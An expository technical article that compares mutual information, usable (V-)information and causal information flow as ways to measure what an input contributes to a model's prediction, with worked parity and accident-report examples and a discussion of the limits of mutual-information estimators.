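# Mutual information, usable information and information flow as measures of what an input contributes to a model's prediction

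## The question and the quantities it needs

Mutual information, usable information and causal information flow measure how much one variable contributes to another. People use them, or close relatives of them, to measure what an input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. Mutual information, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Usable information is the information that a predictor with limited capabilities can extract, and causal information flow depends on what happens when someone sets a variable instead of observing it. The three often give different results for the same input, partly because they quantify different things.

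*AISA* (2026) describes a classifier that takes a written account of a highway construction accident and predicts codes for the event, its source, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. To measure what a word contributed, the system deletes it, runs the classifier on the remaining text and records how far the probability of the code drops. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies the same procedure to whole sentences, deleting the most important ones one after another from classroom transcripts that language models score for teaching quality. For ALBERT base, a small language model, deleting the top sentence changed the prediction by 0.051 on average, almost a quarter of the 0.219 change from deleting the top ten.

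### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose that an accident report contains the sentence "He fell from the scaffold" and that the classifier codes the accident as a fall. "How much did the sentence contribute?" can then mean any of the following:

- How much does the sentence tell about the true label, that is, about whether the accident really was a fall? No particular classifier enters into this.
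- How much does the sentence change this model's output, right or wrong?
- How much does the sentence improve this model's accuracy?

The answers can differ widely. However informative the sentence is about the accident, it does not affect the output or accuracy of a classifier that ignores it. If a classifier has learned to associate one building site with falls, the site's name may change its output a great deal and make it less accurate.

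*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which presents a framework covering many explanation methods, has separate formulas for the last two questions. F(x_S) is the model's prediction when only the parts S of the input x are available. A method that explains the output tracks how F(x_S) changes as parts are added or removed. A method that explains accuracy tracks −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where ℓ is a loss function and y is the true label. A hybrid, −ℓ(F(x_S), F(x)), compares the prediction from S with the prediction from the full input. It has the form of an accuracy score, but a part of the input can score highly by leading the model to the same mistake it made with the full input.

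Published work on language models includes both kinds of quantity. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as scoring each unit of context, such as a retrieved document, by its contribution to a response that the model itself generated, which is influence on the output. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) instead reports how deleting earlier sentences changes a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text that actually follows. A sentence's score can be negative in this case, which means that the model predicted better without it.

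In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call the information that a set of features carries about the true label "universal predictive power", which is the reduction in loss that the best possible model could get from those features. They contrast it with "model-based" predictive power, the reduction that a given model does get. In general, the two are equal only for some optimal models.

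### Log loss, entropy and the lowest possible loss

All the measures start from a probability predictor. This is a function f that takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible outcome; f[x](y) is the probability it gives to outcome y. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened:

log loss = −log₂ f[x](y)

A predictor that gave the outcome a probability of 1/4 has a loss of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 0 at a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

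Log loss can reveal changes in a model's predictions that the share of correct answers does not show. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained four language models for ten passes over a set of sentence pairs. By the tenth pass, the share of correct answers on held-out pairs had fallen only slightly from its peak, but log loss had risen so far that their measure of information was at its lowest for every model. The models had begun to assign lower probabilities to the correct label long before they began to predict the wrong one. "Accuracy" below therefore means low log loss unless the text mentions correct answers.

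The entropy of an outcome Y measures how uncertain it is before anyone sees the input:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If three quarters of all accidents are falls, then H(Y) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) describes entropy as roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the exact value. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain.

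Cross-entropy is the average log loss of a predictor that gives the probabilities q when the true probabilities are p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

A predictor that always gives "fall" a probability of 0.9, when the true share is 0.75, has a cross-entropy of 0.75 × 0.152 + 0.25 × 3.322 = 0.945 bits. This exceeds the entropy by about 0.133 bits. The excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)), which measures how far the predicted distribution q is from the true distribution p.

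The divergence is never negative, and a short argument proves it. For every positive number t, the natural logarithm satisfies ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(y)/p(y), multiply both sides by p(y), and add up over all outcomes that can occur:

Σ p(y) ln (q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is −D(p‖q) times the constant ln 2, so D(p‖q) ≥ 0, and it is zero only when q equals p. Since cross-entropy is entropy plus this divergence, no predictor can have an average log loss below the entropy, and only the predictor that gives the true probabilities reaches it. This limit applies to the average, so the loss on a single case can be lower. When the accident was a fall, the overconfident predictor has a loss of 0.152 bits against 0.415 for the ideal one, but its higher loss on the remaining quarter of cases outweighs that advantage. The average must also be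 taken over the true distribution. A predictor that has memorised its training examples can go below the entropy on those examples, which is why Ethayarajh and colleagues measured loss on held-out data.

The same holds once the predictor has an input. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, when X is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

Let X record whether a report contains a sentence about falling. Suppose half of the reports do, all of those accidents are falls, and half of the other accidents are falls. The overall share of falls is still three quarters, and H(Y|X) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. Covert and colleagues show that the average log loss of any predictor f equals H(Y|X) plus the average divergence between the true probabilities p(y|x) and the predicted probabilities f[x]. The lowest average loss a predictor can reach is therefore H(Y) without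 the input and H(Y|X) with it.

Mutual information is the difference between these two lowest losses:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For the accident reports, the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The second form is a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the joint distribution to the distribution X and Y would have if they were independent. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

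Mutual information is also an average, but a person who asks about one sentence in one report wants the figure for a single case. The logarithm inside the sum, called the pointwise mutual information, gives that figure, which can be negative. When the report contains the sentence and the accident was a fall, the score is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. When the sentence is missing but the accident was still a fall, the score is log₂(0.5/0.75) = −0.585 bits, because the sentence's absence lowered the probability of a fall. When the sentence is missing and the accident was something else, the score is 1 bit. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the three scores average 0.311 bits.

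### The parity example

An even smaller example makes it easier to compare measures. X takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and Y is its parity, which is 0 if X is even and 1 if X is odd.

- H(X) = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits.
- H(Y) = 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 bit.
- H(Y|X) = 0 bits, since the number determines its parity.
- I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

One of the two bits in X determines the parity. The other determines whether the number is in {0, 1} or {2, 3}, and does not affect Y.

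The three questions can have different answers even in this example. Suppose three predictors all give odd and even a probability of 0.5 each when they have no number. When given X, one gives the true parity a probability of 0.9, another stays at 0.5, and the third, which has learned the rule backwards, gives the true parity a probability of 0.1.

| Predictor | Information about the label | Shift in output probability | Fall in log loss |
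|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (0.9) | 1 bit | 0.4 | 0.848 bits |
| Constant (0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| Backwards (0.1) | 1 bit | 0.4 | −2.322 bits |

Mutual information is the same in every row because it depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y. The shift in output does not distinguish the accurate predictor from the backwards one. Only the fall in log loss does, but it does not show that the backwards predictor's outputs would reveal the parity perfectly to anyone who knew to reverse them.

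### Attribution and the null input

Attribution divides credit for a prediction, or for predictive success, among the parts of an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Many methods require the contributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, so the result depends on the reference. Common references include a vector of zeros, the average input and a random example from the training data. The choice of reference is one reason methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

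When the question is what the whole input contributed, the reference is the null input, written ∅, which carries no information about the outcome. For most text tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues use an empty string. They train a second copy of the model on empty strings alone, so that it learns how common each label is. Feeding the empty string to the finished classifier instead could overstate the input's contribution. Suppose the accurate parity predictor, given an empty input it had not been trained on, returned a probability of 0.9 for "odd". Its average loss without the number would be 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits, and the number would seem to contribute 1.737 − 0.152 = 1.585 bits. This exceeds the 1 bit of mutual information only because the starting prediction was so bad.

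Removing one part of an input means replacing it with other values, and the choice of values depends on the question. Values drawn without regard to the rest of the input test how the model responds but, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, routinely produce combinations that never occur in practice. Drawing values that fit the remaining parts keeps the combinations realistic, but a part the model never uses can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither option is better in general, and found that credit-risk modelling and biological discovery needed different ones.

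### What "information flow" means

Researchers often use "information flow" loosely, for whatever passes from an input to a prediction. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term for what passes between pieces of an image and pieces of text inside a model, and tests for it by blocking the attention between them and checking whether the model can still do the task. In the title of Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, the term refers to the mutual information that a network's layers have with the input and the output.

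The term also has several strict meanings. *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks* (2025) tracks Fisher information from layer to layer. Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data, and in a network trained on camera images, around 80% of it reached the output. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) lists mutual information, conditional mutual information, transfer entropy and causation entropy as common measures for processes that unfold in time. Transfer entropy is the information that one process's present gives about another's next state, beyond what the second process's own past gives. *Information Flows?* (2015) uses simple examples to argue that neither transfer entropy nor causation entropy measures a flow.

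Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, object that the usual measures capture correlation, so two parts of a system can share information because of a common past even if nothing passes between them. Their measure uses the probabilities that result from setting a variable from outside. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared it with transfer entropy on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update from their own state and their neighbours'. For influence one cell to the right, transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after also conditioning on the other neighbour, while Ay and Polani's information flow was 0.523 bits. Much of the row repeats a regular pattern, in which a cell's past already predicts its next state. The neighbour therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction there, even though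 changing it would change the cell. Below, "causal information flow" always means Ay and Polani's measure.

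## What mutual information leaves out: direction and the limits of the predictor

Mutual information is a doubtful measure of what an input contributes to a prediction, for two reasons that both have exceptions. It is the same in both directions, and it assumes a predictor that can compute anything.

### The symmetry argument

The joint entropy H(X,Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x, y) is the uncertainty about the pair (X, Y) taken together. Every joint probability factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). Taking minus the logarithm turns these products into sums, and averaging gives

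H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

Subtract H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) from both of the expressions on the right:

H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The left side is I(Y;X) and the right side is I(X;Y). Both equal H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which stays the same when X and Y are swapped.

In the parity example, the number X has 1 bit of mutual information with its parity Y, and calculating from the parity to the number also gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Yet the number determines the parity, while the parity leaves two possible numbers. Dividing by the entropy of the target shows this difference, since 1 bit is all of the uncertainty about the parity and half of the uncertainty about the number. But the two fractions differ only because X has more entropy than Y. They would be equal for any two variables with the same entropy, whichever one influenced the other.

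The argument from symmetry runs as follows:

1. Contribution has a direction. An accident report contributes to the code that a classifier predicts, and the predicted code contributes nothing to the report.
2. A measure of contribution must therefore be able to change when the input and the prediction trade places.
3. Mutual information never changes when they do.
4. Mutual information is therefore not a measure of contribution.

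Philosophers of biology have had the same dispute about genes. *The transmission sense of information* (Bergstrom and Rosvall, 2008) describes an objection by Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths that mutual information captures only correlation. Biologists think of information as passing from genes to an organism's traits, but the mutual information between genes and traits is the same in both directions.

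### Replies to the symmetry argument

Mutual information can rank inputs by how informative they are about a label even though it is symmetric, so the weak point is the claim that a useful measure must change when input and prediction are swapped. An analyst ranking inputs this way has already fixed the label Y as the target and compares I(X₁;Y) with I(X₂;Y). The symmetry of each quantity doesn't affect that comparison. For example, if a sentence about falling has 0.311 bits of mutual information with the accident code and the month of the accident has 0.02 bits, the sentence ranks higher.

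*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) makes the direction explicit by giving the two leftover entropies different roles. When X is the input and Y the target, H(X|Y) is noise, the part of the input that is irrelevant to the target, and H(Y|X) is the information about the target that the input lacks. The parity example has 1 bit of noise and no missing information. Exchanging the input and target would give it no noise and 1 bit of missing information. The mutual information is 1 bit either way, so the direction comes entirely from the analyst's choice of which variable to predict. Bergstrom and Rosvall discuss an example in which what counts as the signal depends on a person's interests. A television viewer wants the broadcast and treats the effects of the weather as interference, but a repairman tunes the set to a known test pattern because he wants to learn about the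 interference.

This reply works for questions about the label. For questions about a model's output, the analyst must still rule out variables that contributed nothing. Suppose a program copies each of a classifier's outputs to a log file. No variable can have more mutual information with the output than this copy, so the copy would come first in any ranking by mutual information, even though it was created after the prediction. An analyst who knows how the system works can exclude the log file, but not on the basis of mutual information alone. Inputs that the model ignores but that are correlated with ones it uses cause the same problem, which is one motivation for causal information flow.

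Bergstrom and Rosvall reply differently. They agree that mutual information is symmetric but find a direction in the data processing inequality, a theorem about chains of variables. In their example, Peter makes an observation X of the state of the world W and sends Paul a signal Y about it. Peter knows as much about what Paul received as Paul knows about what Peter saw, but Paul generally knows less about the world: I(W;X) ≥ I(W;Y).

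For example, let W be the toss of a fair coin, X Peter's reading of it, and Y what Paul hears when Peter reports it. If Peter misreads the coin one time in ten and Paul independently mishears Peter one time in ten, then I(W;X) and I(X;Y) are both 0.531 bits. Paul is wrong about the coin 18% of the time, so I(W;Y) is only 0.320 bits.

But the inequality alone does not give a direction. It requires only that W and Y be independent once X is known, and this condition is the same in both directions. So I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;W) also holds, here with 0.531 against 0.320 bits. We can tell from these numbers that X lies between the other two variables. The chain runs from W to Y because Peter and Paul both care about the coin, which is again a choice of target. Because mutual information is symmetric, it cannot reveal a direction, but we can still use it to rank inputs once we know the direction.

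### Recoding the input

The argument from the limits of predictors is harder to answer:

1. I(X;Y) is the fall in log loss for a predictor without limits.
2. Such a predictor can undo any reversible change to the input, so the change leaves I(X;Y) as it was.
3. Real predictors cannot undo every reversible change, and some changes make an input far more useful or far less useful to them.
4. Two inputs with the same mutual information can therefore differ greatly in what they contribute to a real predictor's success.

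Recoding X reversibly does not change I(X;Y). Let g be a one-to-one function, so that each value x has its own code g(x). The code then occurs as often as x does, both overall and together with each y. The sums for I(X;Y) and I(g(X);Y) therefore have the same terms, p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], and are equal. The same holds for a reversible change to Y.

The parity example shows why this matters when the predictor is limited. Suppose a predictor can only choose a cut-off and give one probability of "odd" below it and another above it. With the numbers in their usual order, the best it can do is separate 0 (or 3) from the rest, which lowers the log loss by 0.311 bits. If the labels 1 and 2 are swapped, the even numbers are labelled 0 and 1 and the odd numbers 2 and 3. A cut-off in the middle then separates them perfectly and lowers the log loss by 1 bit. The mutual information is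 1 bit both before and after the swap.

### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality extends this result to changes that are not reversible. Let T be anything computed from X, possibly with the help of random noise that has no connection to Y. Then

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing an input cannot increase its mutual information with the label. Any predictor of Y from T also gives a predictor of Y from X, which computes T from X and then applies the original predictor. If computing T involves noise, the new predictor can average its probabilities over the noise, which never raises the expected log loss because −log is convex. The lowest loss achievable from X is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from T. Since the loss without any input is H(Y) in both cases, X has at least as much mutual information with Y as T has.

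For example, if T is the answer to "is the number 2 or more?", I(T;Y) is 0, because half of the numbers are odd whichever the answer is. If T is the answer to "is the number 0?", I(T;Y) is 0.311 bits. If T is the parity itself, I(T;Y) is 1 bit, the same as I(X;Y), even though the processing has discarded half of the entropy in X.

The proof assumes that the predictor can compute T from X, which is always true of a predictor without limits but may not be true of a real one. This is why real predictors often do better with a processed input than with the original, an improvement that mutual information cannot measure.

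Mutual information is still useful as an upper bound. No predictor, however powerful, can use the input to bring average log loss more than I(X;Y) below the best loss achievable without the input. If I(X;Y) is zero, an analyst can discard the input without trying any models.

### Encrypted messages

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) illustrates the gap between unlimited and real predictors with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them and read the plans.

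They make the case exact with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme in which the key for encrypting messages is public. Once the key is fixed, each plain text corresponds to one encrypted text, and anyone with unlimited computation could recover either from the other. Encrypting all the accident reports would therefore not change their mutual information with any label, including the accident codes, but a classifier that processes ordinary language would get almost nothing from the encrypted text. Decrypting the reports would make them useful to the classifier again, which would increase their usable information but leave their mutual information with the codes unchanged.

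The example relies on the public key. Suppose instead that the sender encrypts a one-bit message by flipping it or leaving it alone according to a secret coin toss. The encrypted bit then has no mutual information with the message, and unlimited computing power would not help to read it. Mutual information therefore shows whether a message can be recovered, but not how hard it is to recover.

Xu and colleagues accept the data processing inequality as a theorem. They consider it the right property for analysing communication, where it limits how much information can pass through a channel, but a poor one for machine learning. Much of machine learning consists of turning raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into features from which simple models can predict well. The inequality means that those features cannot have more mutual information with the label than the pixels had, so extracting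 them never counts as an improvement when measured by mutual information alone.

Limited computing power also makes the direction of prediction matter, which mutual information ignores. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. A computer does it almost instantly, but recovering the primes from the product seems to take impractically long. The mutual information between the primes and their product is the same in both directions, but a realistic predictor can only get the product from the primes.

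Xu and colleagues demonstrated a milder case with generated videos of moving digits. The motion was deterministic, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and no method could use those values to put the frames in order. When they instead measured how well a particular kind of neural network could predict one frame from another, they recovered the order of frames up to eight steps apart.

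### Why a deterministic classifier always gets the same answer

So far Y has been the true label. It may seem that replacing it with the model's output Ŷ would solve the problem of the unlimited predictor, since the output comes from the real model. For a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, the opposite happens. Armano writes the mutual information between an input and the result of a transformation as

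I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the input. A deterministic classifier leaves no such uncertainty, so H(Ŷ|X) = 0 and

I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ)

The whole input thus always has as much mutual information with the output as the output has entropy. This depends only on how often the classifier gives each answer. Here are five classifiers for the parity example:

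| Rule for the answer | I(X;Ŷ) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Odd" for 1 and 3 | 1 bit | 100% |
| "Odd" for 0 and 2 | 1 bit | 0% |
| "Odd" for 2 and 3 | 1 bit | 50% |
| "Odd" for everything except 0 | 0.811 bits | 75% |
| "Odd" for every number | 0 bits | 50% |

The classifier that is always wrong has the same mutual information as the perfect one, and more than the one that is right three times out of four. The rules also use different properties of the number, which can't be identified from the mutual information. An accident classifier that uses the meaning of the report, one that uses only the name of the building site and one that assigns codes by counting the letters would all have the same mutual information if they gave each code equally often. Only a value of zero is informative about the model, because it means the output never varies.

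The result also holds when the input is continuous and the output is a class. *GILBO* (2018) gives the example of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, with its sign as the output. Determining the number exactly would take infinitely many yes-or-no questions, but the sign answers one of them, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

A classifier's probabilities, unlike its classes, can vary continuously, and then the mutual information between input and output is usually infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for any deterministic network in which a continuous input produces a continuous output. If the outputs are divided into ever smaller intervals, the input still determines which interval the output is in, so the number of bits grows without limit. On a real computer, the limited precision of the arithmetic keeps the value finite. *GILBO* puts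 the limit at 26 bits for each dimension of its input, but this limit comes from the number format, not the model.

The same problem has affected research on the layers inside a network. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis describes training as a short phase in which the network reduces its errors and a longer one in which its layers lose information about the input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews later work that disputed the second phase. In a deterministic network with smoothly increasing activation functions, different inputs produce different values in each layer, even if the differences are tiny. Throughout training, the mutual information between the input and a layer is therefore H(X) for a discrete input and infinite for a continuous one.

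The apparent loss came from estimating mutual information by sorting the layer's values into bins. As training brought inputs of the same class closer together, more of them fell into the same bin, so the estimates tracked how tightly the inputs clustered. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows that the estimate depends heavily on bin size. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most points share one bin and the estimate falls close to zero. As a remedy, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe adding random noise to the output of every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on what the network has learned.

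Randomness in the final output has a similar effect. If the accurate parity predictor, which gives the true parity a probability of 0.9, samples its answers from its probabilities, then H(Ŷ|X) is 0.469 bits and I(X;Ŷ) is 0.531 bits. With the same sampling, I(X;Ŷ) is also 0.531 bits for the backwards predictor, which gives the true parity a probability of 0.1, and zero for a predictor that always gives 0.5. The mutual information now reflects how strongly the answer depends on the input, but still not whether the answer is right.

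Parts of an input can also differ in their mutual information with the output, even when the classifier is deterministic. In binary, the four numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11. For the classifier that answers "odd" for 1 and 3, the last digit has 1 bit of mutual information with the output and the first digit has none. For the classifier that answers "odd" for 2 and 3, the first digit has 1 bit and the last has none. In both cases, the digit with 1 bit is the one the classifier uses, but only because the two digits are independent.

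### Estimating mutual information from samples

All these figures come from known probabilities, but an analyst usually has only a sample. Using the observed frequencies as probabilities fails for inputs such as text. Among a thousand accident reports, probably no two are identical. Each report then appears once with one label, so within the sample it determines the label perfectly. The estimate of H(Y|X) is zero, and the estimated mutual information is the full entropy of the label, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

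Grouping similar inputs helps only when there are few dimensions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how many samples are needed. If each dimension has a range of size A and the finest detail in the distribution has size a, the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the number of dimensions of X and Y together. With ten distinguishable steps in each of ten dimensions, this means much more than ten billion samples.

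Neural networks offer a way to avoid filling the whole space with samples. One common approach, the contrastive estimator, trains a network f to give high scores to pairs (x, y) that belong together and low scores to mismatched pairs. For a batch of N true pairs, the estimate is

(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ]

Each term is the logarithm of a true pair's score divided by the average score of xᵢ paired with every y in the batch. This estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. All scores are positive and the average includes the true pair, so the denominator is at least f(xᵢ, yᵢ)/N and the ratio is at most N.

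With a batch of 128 pairs, the estimate cannot exceed 7 bits. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the method to data with 8 bits of mutual information, the estimate levelled off near 7 however many samples they used. Measuring 20 bits would require a batch of more than a million pairs, and the network would have to score every x with every y, which is about a trillion combinations.

The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such ceiling but becomes unstable. It uses the ratio r(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), whose logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. Part of the calculation is an average of r over mismatched pairs. The true value of this average is always 1, but rare pairs with enormous ratios may account for most of it.

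Suppose that X takes 1,024 equally likely values and Y is a copy of X, so that I(X;Y) is 10 bits. If we pair values of X and Y at random, on average one pair in 1,024 matches and has a ratio of 1,024, while every other pair has a ratio of 0. The expected ratio is 1, as it should be, but a sample of 100 random pairs has a 91% chance of containing no match and so averaging 0.

The variance of r in this example is 1,024 − 1 = 1,023. In general it is at least 2^I − 1, where I is the mutual information in bits. This is because the average of r² over mismatched pairs equals the average of r over true pairs, which is at least 2^I because the exponential function is convex. Subtracting the square of the mean, which is 1, gives the bound. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of the NWJ estimate from N samples is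 therefore at least (2^I − 1)/N once the network has found the best scoring function. The estimate is in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. Keeping its standard deviation down to 1 nat takes at least 1,023 samples when the true value is 10 bits, and more than a million when it is 20 bits. A worse scoring function can give a lower variance, but the estimate is then further off on average.

Song and Ermon also tested whether estimates obey the basic rules of mutual information when X and Y are images. The estimate should be zero for independent images, should not rise when an image is processed, and should double when two independent copies of the problem are combined. None of the estimators they tested passed all three tests.

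Better estimators cannot remove the difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method produces a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution, the bound it gives from N samples will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. With a million samples, that is about 47 bits. This is because N samples with no repeated values could have come from a distribution over a small multiple of N² values, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N nats.

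McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up a guaranteed bound on mutual information. An analyst can instead train one predictor with the input and one without, and take the difference between their log losses. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. It is close to the definition of usable information.

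These ceilings matter most when the true value is large. For a label it is often small, since I(X;Y) cannot exceed H(Y). With ten classes, H(Y) is at most 3.32 bits, well below the ceiling for a batch of 128. But even a small value can be hard to estimate if the inputs are complicated. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) created pairs of images that shared only their class, so they knew the true mutual information. On raw images of handwritten digits with a true value of 2.3 nats (3.32 bits), the NWJ estimate was off by 1.36 nats. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the neural estimators they tested on raw pixels failed completely. After another network compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, three estimators, including the contrastive one and NWJ, had errors of at most 0.03 nats.

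The compression cannot have increased the true mutual information, because of the data processing inequality. It changed how easily a network could find that information. An estimator that relies on a trained network is also a limited predictor, so its estimate depends on how the input is encoded, even though the true mutual information does not.

Mutual information can be estimated accurately in many dimensions when the dependence is simple. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of mutual information through only 10 hidden dimensions, and 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. When the same 4 bits were spread over 500 hidden dimensions, the estimate was still far too low with about 100,000 samples. For pairs of noisy 784-pixel images of the same digit, they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, against a true value of about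 3.3. Foresti and colleagues found that no method was best in all conditions. Simple methods that compare each point with its nearest neighbours did best in few dimensions, while methods based on generative models did better with many dimensions and large values of mutual information but needed more samples.

### When mutual information is a good answer

Neither objection is serious when the analyst has fixed the label as the target, the variables have few possible values, and the predictor is close to optimal.

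When an input has few values, a predictor can store a separate probability for every combination of input and label. The encoding of the input then doesn't matter, because the predictor can learn a new table for the new code. The cut-off predictors failed on the numbers from 0 to 3 in their usual order, but a table with four rows would predict parity perfectly in any order.

Estimating mutual information is also feasible when the variables have few possible values. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) proves that for two variables with S possible values each, a good estimator needs a number of samples proportional to S²/ln S, while an estimator that uses the observed frequencies directly needs a number proportional to S². An ordinary set of records is enough to estimate the mutual information between a yes-or-no feature of an accident report and a handful of codes.

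The closer a predictor is to optimal, the better mutual information describes what it gains from an input. If the predictor's loss without the input is the lowest possible, its gain is I(X;Y) minus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the ones it predicts from the input. The accurate parity predictor gains 0.848 of the available 1 bit, and one that gives the true parity a probability of 0.99 gains 0.986 bits. With a small table, an analyst can estimate the divergence by comparing the predictions with the observed frequencies. With images or text, the true probabilities are usually unknown, so a low gain may mean either that the input is uninformative or that the model has failed to use it.

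These conditions fix the problem only when mutual information measures what an input reveals about the label. They do not help for the output of a deterministic classifier, because I(X;Ŷ) equals H(Ŷ) no matter how few values there are or how good the classifier is.

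## Usable information: what a limited predictor can extract

Usable information is the amount by which an input lowers the best log loss that a limited set of predictors can reach. Mutual information is the same reduction when all predictors are allowed. Xu and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 as predictive V-information, where V is the limited set.

### The definition

Let Ω be the set of all functions that take either an input value x or the null input ∅ and return a probability for each outcome. A predictive family V is a subset of Ω that satisfies optional ignorance, which means that if some predictor in V returns the distribution P for some input, V also contains a predictor that returns P for every input, including ∅.

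Logistic regression on a single number x meets the condition. It gives one of two outcomes the probability 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)). If the slope b is zero, the prediction is the same for every x, and the intercept a can set it to any probability between 0 and 1. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of a small neural network that ignores an input when that input's weights are zero. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, most neural networks easily meet the condition if training can change all their parameters.

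Each predictive family has two restricted entropies, one without the input and one with it:

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The infimum, written inf, is the largest number that no predictor's loss falls below. A family may come as close to it as we like without reaching it. The two searches are separate, so one predictor may be best without the input and another with it. Usable information is the difference between the results:

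I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Without optional ignorance, usable information can be negative. Suppose a set contains only the backwards parity predictor. Its loss is 1 bit without the number and 3.322 bits with it, so the number has −2.322 bits of usable information. The result is negative only because no predictor in the set can ignore the number. Adding the constant predictors that optional ignorance requires lowers the best loss with the number to 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

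The same argument works for any family V. Suppose P is the best distribution that V can return without the input. By optional ignorance, V contains a predictor that returns P for every x, and this predictor has the same loss with the input as without it. H_V(Y|X) therefore cannot exceed H_V(Y|∅), so usable information is never negative.

Usable information is also zero whenever X and Y are independent. The labels then have the same frequencies for every x, so the distribution a predictor returns for a particular x would predict them equally well if it were returned without the input. No prediction from x can therefore be better than the best one from ∅.

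### Two special cases

If V contains all predictors, the lowest losses are H(Y) and H(Y|X), and usable information equals mutual information.

If the outcome is a number and the predictors are linear and Gaussian, usable information is the variance that a linear regression explains. Each predictor in this family returns a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a + bx. Minus the natural logarithm of its density at y is

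(y − a − bx)² + ½ ln π

The average loss is therefore the mean squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best prediction is the mean of Y, and the squared error is Var(Y). With the input, the error is the variance left around the regression line. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so

I_V(X→Y) = Var(Y) − residual variance = R² × Var(Y)

in nats, where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains.

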